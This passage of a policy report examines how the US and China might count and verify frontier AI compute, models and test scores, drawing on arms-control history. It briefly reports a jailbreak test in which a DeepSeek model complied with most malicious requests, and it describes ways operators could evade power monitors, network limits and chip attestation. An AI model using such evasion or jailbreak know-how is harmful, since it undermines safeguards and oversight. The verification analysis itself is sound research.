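Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, A needs to detect only 11 per cent of failed attempts, but this rises to 71 per cent if the chance of success is 30 per cent. Battleships took years to build, so a navy was unlikely to finish one before its rivals noticed.

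B can raise *τ* by letting inspectors in, but they may also see things that would help A in a war or an arms race. With enough access, A would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to keep B from cheating, but not so much that B becomes unsafe. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even though one would save both sides money. The model implies that if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

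In Coe and Vaynman's starkest example, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

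Governments may also want to hide military weakness. Britain resisted inspections of its forces in the early 1930s partly because its military stocks were so low. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if the shortage became known, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

In the INF Treaty talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The CFE rule that kept inspectors out of buildings with narrow doors also limited what inspections revealed.

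Coe and Vaynman studied arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, and they infer that the trade-off explains a substantial share of failures to control arms. Their evidence shows that officials worried about spying in very different periods, but it is less clear how often that worry decided the outcome, because a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can also object to inspectors.

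### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that an agreement needs more checking when military and civilian uses look alike. Inspections also become riskier as a technology spreads through the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors can learn about many things the agreement does not cover.

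| | Few uses | Many uses in the armed forces or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to limits | Armoured vehicles, aircraft and warships: limits with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and, since 1970, space technology: almost no limits |

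Vaynman and Volpe studied 29 cases covering 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period. Five cases fall into what they call the "dead zone". The only arms control agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Space technology moved into this group as it developed. Early satellites had few uses, and the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. In 1984 the American government reported that inspections might reveal too much about other space systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

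The success of SALT has been used as evidence for both theories. Talks on a missile freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles became easier to recognise. Soviet missiles had used launch pads like those of space rockets, but by the late 1960s they were going into silos. The two changes came so close together that SALT cannot show which mattered more. The dead zone also contains few cases, and its drone case begins only in 2006, so the lack of a treaty by 2020 is weak evidence that one is impossible.

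SIPRI's estimate of Chinese spending nevertheless fits the argument. Two of its least certain items are research funding and the coast guard, where SIPRI had to guess how much of each was military. Most of the other cases involve tanks, missiles and warships, which few people would mistake for civilian goods. The record of military figures may therefore look better than it would for technologies with more civilian uses.

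### Objections to the theory

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) adds to the theory, noting that the original article offered only preliminary ideas about when the trade-off is severe. A state will accept a sensor more readily if it can confirm exactly what the sensor records. Otherwise, a more powerful sensor may make agreement harder.

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval often creates the opportunity for one. Upheaval therefore helps explain, along with monitoring costs, why rivals reach an agreement in one year and not another. A state that is sure its rival would cheat won't sign an agreement, but if new leaders or unrest make it less sure, it may risk one with intrusive inspections. In 1987, for example, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended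 to cooperate. When states that already trust each other develop doubts, they write down their informal understanding and add some light reporting.

Another difficulty is that no technical measurement determines how much checking is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. That year's treaty left out underground tests. If officials can demand more inspections whenever they dislike a deal, a failed negotiation does not prove that the trade-off was severe. Coe and Vaynman partly answer this objection by examining what officials said privately at the time.

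The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues instead that the main obstacle is the lack of a common goal for arms control to serve, because China and Russia want to change the existing order while the United States wants to stabilise it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says more cautiously that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can work out how to enforce it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arms control is possible even between hostile states, as long as both would gain from avoiding the cost of competition.

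Russia's behaviour supports each side of this argument at different times. When it suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, it complained mainly about the limits on its forces rather than what inspectors might see. When it refused to send its Vienna Document data in 2023, it said the data would reach Ukraine, the danger Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Credible figures and accepted figures

A figure is credible if there is good reason to believe it, but people may still refuse to use it. China, for example, rejected the American entries on Taiwan in the UN register without ever disputing the numbers. Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons was true, but Iraq would not allow the access that could have made the claim credible.

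Doubtful figures can also spread widely, as the Georgetown suggestion of 3,000 Chinese warheads did in the press.

Governments sometimes accept a number they know is false, such as New START's count of one warhead for each bomber. Both governments knew the rule, so neither could use it to deceive the other. It could mislead only outsiders who mistook the treaty total for the size of the arsenal.

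## What could be counted in frontier AI

The CFE Treaty could limit tanks because 22 governments had agreed on what a tank was. Governments have no such agreement on frontier AI, and they could count at least six different quantities.

| Quantity | Unit | What outsiders can see | What the number misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chips, or H100-equivalents | Company accounts and customs records, but rarely the chips | Memory, links between chips, software |
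| Data centres | Megawatts of power | Buildings and cooling equipment, by satellite | Which chips are inside and what they are doing |
| Large training runs | Total calculations | Very little | Better methods, and runs just below the threshold |
| Models released | One model | Nearly everything | Quality, and models that companies keep to themselves |
| Spending | Dollars or yuan | The accounts of listed companies | Changes in what the money buys |
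| Test scores | Share of tasks solved | Results for any model that outsiders can run | Skills that the test leaves out |

### Converting chips to a common unit

Counting chips does not capture differences in their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The combined computing power of quarterly shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster.

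Analysts therefore convert chips to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is faster but less precise than using formats with more digits. The method resembles SIPRI's trend-indicator value, but it relies mostly on speeds that manufacturers disclose, so readers can redo the calculation.

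*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's B300 at about 2.5. On those figures, 100,000 910Cs count as 76,000 H100s and 100,000 B300s count as 250,000, so it takes about 3.3 of the Huawei chips to match one B300. The other rows below use the manufacturers' specifications.

| Basis of comparison | Ascend 910C | B300 | 910Cs needed to match one B300 |
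|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 0.76 H100-equivalents | 2.5 H100-equivalents | 3.3 |
| 4-bit operations | No 4-bit mode, so no faster than at 8-bit | About three times its 8-bit speed | About 10 |
| Memory | 128 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 2.3 |
| Data read from memory per second | 3.2 terabytes | 8 terabytes | 2.5 |
| Data exchanged with other chips per second | 0.78 terabytes | 1.8 terabytes | 2.3 |

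Developers use 4-bit numbers mostly to run finished models, so the ratio of 10 would be a poor guide to training. Memory speed also matters most for running models. The H20 is an extreme case, counting as only 0.15 H100s by 8-bit operations but as 1.2 by memory speed. Nvidia designed this chip to comply with American export limits, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

A national total of computing capacity means little if it leaves out the number format. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China aimed to have 300 exaflops of computing capacity in 2025, or 300 billion billion calculations per second, using 32-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 67 trillion standard 32-bit calculations per second, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. A reader who took it for an 8-bit figure would get about 150,000 H100s.

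H100-equivalents also measure peak speed, which chips rarely reach. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange results, and slow links leave them waiting. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by joining up to 15,488 of them with optical links (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). But Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". A Chinese developer may therefore get less out of each H100-equivalent than an American developer does.

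Any total would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a yearly declaration of chips could be too low by a factor of three before the next one arrived. Tank holdings changed far more slowly, so a yearly CFE declaration was still useful after ten months.

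### Counting a data centre from outside

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity in November 2026 without any help from the company:

1. They bought satellite images and looked for buildings with dense cooling equipment, because AI chips give off a great deal of heat. They left out one of the campus's three zones, where the buildings had few cooling towers. Four buildings remained.
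2. They estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that the four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and water vapour suggested that three of the buildings were running.
3. They inferred which chips were inside from estimates of what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in the three working buildings.
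4. They converted these chips to about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Huawei's Horinger site has about 7 per cent as much capacity as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate for Horinger has a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, the true percentage could be between 3 and 12. The images are good evidence that Horinger is much smaller, but they don't show exactly how much smaller.

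The third step is the weakest, because outsiders cannot see the chips and power is a poor proxy for them. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's entry for the site in a public register of data centres, projects that the site's power will roughly double by early 2028 while its compute rises by only 74 per cent. The next building should hold about 76,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips and add 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.49 per chip, which is less than the older 910C gets. The counting rule treats the two chips' 8-bit speeds as equivalent, although the 910C's is for integers, which are of little use in training, and the 950DT's is for the floating-point numbers that training needs.

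Compact data centres may be harder to find. Li (2026), in *GT Economic Investigates*, describes a Chinese cluster of 100,000 AI processors in a hall of about 2,000 square metres in Zhengzhou. Its cooling equipment and power supply might still be visible from above, but an analyst would need to know where to look.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, which covers more than 1,000 facilities and includes ordinary data centres, is over 24 gigawatts, against 56 for the United States. That is a US-to-China ratio of about 2.3 to 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a ratio of 5 to 1 for the performance of AI supercomputers, and Epoch AI's customs data give about 7 to 1 for AI compute since 2022. All three ratios could be right, because they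 cover different equipment and periods. A government could still choose the one that suited its argument, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact did with tank counts.

### Training runs, models and spending

Some laws already set thresholds for the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The three working buildings at Horinger could reach the Californian threshold in about 36 days if their chips used 16-bit numbers and ran at 40 per cent of peak speed. A satellite might show that the cooling fans were turning throughout, but they would also turn if the chips were answering customers' questions instead of training a model.

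A training threshold has the same weakness as the Vienna Document's threshold for observers, since a developer can stay just below it. The developer could also start from an existing model and leave that model's training calculations out of the total. Even an accurate total would not reflect improvements in method. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

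Released models are hard to count, even though they are easy to see. In November 2026 OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on a marketplace in eight variants, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A register could enter these as one model family, two models or eight variants. A count of models would also give a small model the same weight as the world's best model.

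Spending avoids that problem, but prices change too fast for it to be a good measure of compute. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 2.5 times as much computing performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. Coverage is also uneven. Listed American companies publish their investment, but Everlyn and colleagues point out that the largest tenant of China's data centres files no such accounts with American regulators.

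### A sudden change that a chip count would miss

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that came next, the loss for that piece is −log *p*. The published figure is an average over many pieces.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for recent models. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct continuation has risen from 37 to 47 per cent.

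In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Chip sales show no such break. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Anyone tracking only the global chip supply would have missed the change at OpenAI.

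gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so two years of research and unused computing capacity may have taken effect at once. That would make the new rate a poor forecast of next year's, but it would not rescue the chip count. If gw is right, the chips arrived long before the improvement.

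The trend may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this, that OpenAI admits its test data are limited, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the curve's shape.

Even an accurate loss would be an incomplete measure of capability, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for good results on practice tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that among downloadable models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models.

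According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability did not break from their trends when OpenAI's loss did. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer outputs. The sevenfold change is therefore good evidence that pretraining improved faster, but not that AI capabilities improved seven times as fast.

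Pachocki wants developers to compare their models' losses. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's numbers are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz notes that loss depends on the test text and on how each model splits it into tokens. Rivals would need a common text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI could hardly give competitors its private code to use as that text.

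### Two scores for one model

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The test puts models in unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the model needed a special setup to get this score. It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, quoted in Mowshowitz's review of the model.

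The setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. An earlier version of the model showed a similar gap in September.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
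|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The newer model beats the older one by 7.6 points on the standard setup but by only 0.1 on the adapted setup, because the older model had almost reached the maximum there. Changing the setup moves the newer model's score by 29.7 points, about four times the gain between versions on the standard setup. A rival that scored 85 per cent on the standard setup would appear well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra or well behind it, depending on which of Astra's scores a table printed.

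*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the September result to the software around the model, which preserved the model's reasoning but did not solve the games for it. The scores from the standard and adapted setups are both true. The standard setup gives every model the same conditions, while the adapted one probably comes closer to what a developer can get out of its own model.

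An agreement would have to specify the reasoning effort as well as the setup, because GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard setup ranged from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. The rules would also need to cover the number of attempts, outside tools and the money a tester may spend. Results also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

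Tests also become less useful over time. Faisal reports that the winning score in the yearly competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 to 91 per cent between 2025 and 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. SIPRI recalculates its figures for past arms deliveries when it changes its rules, but a tester may be unable to retest a model that its developer has withdrawn.

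### Where the count would stop

Even with an agreed unit, governments would have to decide which models and chips belong to which country. They would also have to decide whether to count unreleased models, because a count of released models leaves out the strongest ones while companies are still using them internally. OpenAI's loss data include such a model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit. Counting internal models would require a rule for when a model begins to exist, because developers save many versions during one training run.

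A register could assign chips rented abroad to the country where they are located, their owner's country or their user's country. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that Chinese users have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. If the register assigned chips by location, none of this compute would count as Chinese, much as tanks beyond the Urals did not count under the CFE Treaty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a company uses from the compute it owns, which would help avoid counting the same chips twice.

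Smuggled chips are hard to count as well as to define. If a dealer exports 10,000 chips legally to one country and then smuggles them into another, customs records still include them in the first country's total, and neither the dealer nor the final buyer has a reason to correct the records. Smugglers also trade in parts, so the counting rules would have to cover those too, although smuggled parts might matter less than they seem to. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

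Open weights would also complicate a register. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them. Everlyn and colleagues mention GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as recent Chinese examples. A register could credit such a model to China because a Chinese company trained it, but an American company with enough chips could run it the day it was released. Someone might also train the model further and release it under another name, so the register would need a rule for how much a model must change before it counts as new.

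The hardest line to draw may be between civilian and military use. Cottier and Bye think that Horinger probably serves a variety of users, and the same chips can switch within a day from running a shopping assistant to analysing satellite images for an army. Governments could avoid judging each use by counting every chip above a certain speed. SALT II's counting rule for multiple-warhead missiles likewise ignored what was inside each silo. Such a rule for chips would greatly overstate military capacity, but inspectors would not need to know what each chip was running.

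## Who could report AI figures and who could check them

Under the CFE Treaty, each government declared tanks that its own army owned. Private companies own most advanced AI chips and train nearly all frontier models, so a government would have to collect figures from them before it could declare any. Several governments already collect some of these figures, but they designed almost none of the reports for comparing countries.

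### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to report

The American and Chinese talks on AI grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident. Before the visit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

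*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says Chinese negotiators wanted the next round of talks to define a "major risk" and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. They also wanted consequences for a side that failed to report. The post argues that without such reports, nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks are changing.

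Incident reports of this kind would provide data on failures, not on how much compute or capability a country has. They would resemble the Vienna Document's notices of exercises more than the CFE Treaty's lists of tanks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

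The next round was due in November, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. Presidents Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, the Chinese news site Caixin published a commentary by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a caption that still listed the round for that month.

In the main AI news from Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) mentions an earlier agreement, from November 2024, on AI in nuclear command and control. Neither side has explained how the new pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The pledge contains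 no figures, and it is hard to think of anything outsiders could count to test it.

Some American officials want the talks to stay narrow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two governments could exchange figures without a global body, but his warning suggests that even a modest permanent arrangement would meet resistance.

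IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing forum modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed incidents at sea since 1998. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials and companies. But China suspended the maritime meetings from August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, until April 2024. An exchange of AI figures in a similar forum could also stop for reasons unconnected with AI, as China's reports to the UN arms register did.

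The idea of an incident channel is several years old. The early 2023 workshop behind *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* discussed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, watermarks, joint exercises and shared test data. Governments have since taken up some of these measures, but none of those discussed would have required a country to declare its compute.

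### What companies tell regulators

A national declaration could draw on reports that companies already have to make. Four sets of rules show how much is available.

| Rules | What developers report | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework and a public report on each new frontier model; to the state, incidents within 15 days and summaries of the risks from models used internally | Trade secrets and security details, which developers may redact; the reports to the state |
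| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar public framework; incidents within 72 hours | Similar redactions |
| EU AI Act | Notice when a model reaches 10²⁵ training calculations; technical documents for the EU's AI Office on request | Most of the technical documents |
| China's rules on generative AI | A security assessment and information on training data before a service opens to the public | The assessment; the regulator publishes the names of services and companies |

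The American state laws collect little that would help to build an indicator. California does not ask how far a model exceeds its training compute threshold, so a developer that used ten times as much compute as another could file the same report. The state's emergency services office will publish only anonymised summaries of the incidents it hears about. California may still matter as a testing ground, because state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could build trust with China before Washington was ready to.

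The European rules require much more useful numbers. A developer's technical documents must include the model's size, the amount of computation and time used to train it, and its known or estimated energy consumption. The EU may therefore hold better official figures on some American models than the US government does. It could publish totals by country without naming companies, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company a number came from. The rules cover only models on the European market, so they exclude any that a developer keeps for its own use.

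China's rules mainly govern what chatbots tell the public. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 generative AI services. The main technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of them. The test measures whether a service avoids banned content, not how capable it is. A laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the public does not have to register it.

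The United States briefly had something closer to a national register. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations and about the location and power of any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations per second. A cluster would need about 100,000 H100 chips, running at their 16-bit speed, to reach that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule for regular reports.

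### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests other countries' models as well as American ones. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it didn't need the company's help.

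The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

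The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had an interest in the result, as the Pentagon does in its report on China's forces. Commerce was promoting American AI abroad when its Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But anyone with enough chips can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, so outsiders can check much of CAISI's work in a way they can't check the Pentagon's warhead totals.

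Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had published its own safety results in a *Nature* paper. The paper rated its R1 model as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much safer when run behind DeepSeek's filter for risky requests. CAISI tested the weights without that filter, so both results may be fair. CAISI's applies to people who download the model, while DeepSeek's better score applies to people who use the company's website. The Chinese foreign ministry has focused less on methods. When several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices earlier in 2025, it accused them of politicising trade and technology.

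CAISI's method works only for models that China releases. A Chinese agency could not test the leading American models in the same way, because their developers don't publish the weights. It could buy access where the companies allow it, but would then be testing the model and its filters together.

### Independent institutes

Research institutes can publish figures without waiting for either government. Epoch AI's chip and data-centre estimates are the best-developed example, and like SIPRI, it publishes its methods. Sceptics can also question its funding, as they can SIPRI's. Epoch AI did not disclose until December 2024 that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, its mathematics test for AI models, and had access to most of the problems. This does not make its estimates of Chinese chips wrong, but it would give a Chinese official an easy reason to dismiss them.

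China also has institutes that count compute. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, estimated that the United States had about 32 per cent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2023 and China about 26 per cent. This ratio of 1.2 to 1 is far below Epoch AI's 7 to 1, but the academy also counted ordinary computing. An American and a Chinese institute making a joint estimate would first have to agree on which machines to include.

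### Ways to check the figures

Researchers have proposed several ways to check AI figures. Most test whether a declared item is what its owner claims, and few can find an item that nobody declared.

| Check | What it could detect | What it could miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Registered chips that have disappeared or moved | Chips that never entered the registry | The parts exist, but the two countries share no registry |
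| Satellite images | Large data centres, and roughly how much power they can use | Small sites; the type and use of the chips | Researchers already use them |
| Power and network monitors | Signs of a large training run at a known site | Runs that an operator disguises; undeclared sites | Available equipment, but no agreed access |
| Inspection of data centres | The number and type of chips | What the chips are calculating, without special tools | Possible once governments agree on access |
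| Hardware that attests to its workload | Which software a chip is running | Chips without the feature; tampering by the owner | On sale for less sensitive uses |

A *chip registry* would list each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors could check a random sample of the registered chips. If a country registered 100,000 chips and 1 per cent were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Chips that were never registered are harder to find. For American chips, inspectors could compare the manufacturer's sales with the buyers' entries, as readers of the UN register compare exports with imports. But Huawei sells mainly within China, so the same government would have authority over both sets of records.

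Checking becomes harder if the rules cover small clusters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and track AI chips. It would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Satellites could not find a cluster near that threshold, because 16 H100s fit in two standard servers.

A registry could also check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, since the network may just be busy. In late 2025 Nvidia developed optional location software for its customers. China is suspicious of such features, and in July 2025 its internet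 regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip.

*Power monitors and network taps* show more about a known site than a satellite does. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists both among the tools for checking narrow claims without seeing a model's weights. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and pause together, so the site's power use rises and falls sharply. An operator could hide this pattern with batteries or dummy calculations.

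Network limits may be harder to evade. Suppose inspectors let groups of chips exchange only 1 gigabyte per second. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, so one exchange of updates between groups would take 33 minutes, and 10,000 exchanges would take 231 days. Answering users' questions needs far less traffic and could continue. But in 2023 Google DeepMind published a training method called DiLoCo that, in tests on small models, needed about 500 times less communication. If it worked as well on the trillion-parameter model, the communication time would fall from 231 days to 11 hours.

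Inspectors inside a data centre could count chips as CFE inspectors counted tanks, but they would learn little else by looking. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that even a person in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools.

One such tool is to repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of a model during training, and inspectors would pick one at random, rerun the next stretch on a computer they trusted, and compare their results with the developer's. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Getting an exact match therefore requires controlling every piece of software involved, which is much harder for a huge training run than for one answer from a finished model.

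*Attestation* uses the chip itself to provide evidence of what software it has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a fingerprint of that software. An outsider can then check the signature. Nvidia's H100 and later Blackwell chips can already do a version of this, which the industry calls confidential computing. However, the Oxford researchers think that highly sensitive work would need serious investment in more secure data centres. In October 2025 academics announced TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract keys from protected processors and forge such signatures. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the owner of a data centre always has.

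*Verification for International AI Governance* nevertheless estimates that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and describes its assumptions as pessimistic. The estimate seems plausible for large declared sites. Checks on small or hidden ones depend more on people. The United Nations brief on frontier AI lists whistleblower protection among its methods, and an employee might reveal a hidden cluster that no sensor could find. Whistleblowing would probably work better in California, where SB 53 protects such employees, than in China.

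### A joint proposal from November 2026

Shih and 11 co-authors published the broadest recent attempt to fit these checks to the two countries on 24 November 2026. The co-authors include Wang Dong of Peking University, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Shih and colleagues argue that verification would let the two governments cooperate on more risks, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. They treat past cooperation as a guide to both the limits and the possibilities of verification.

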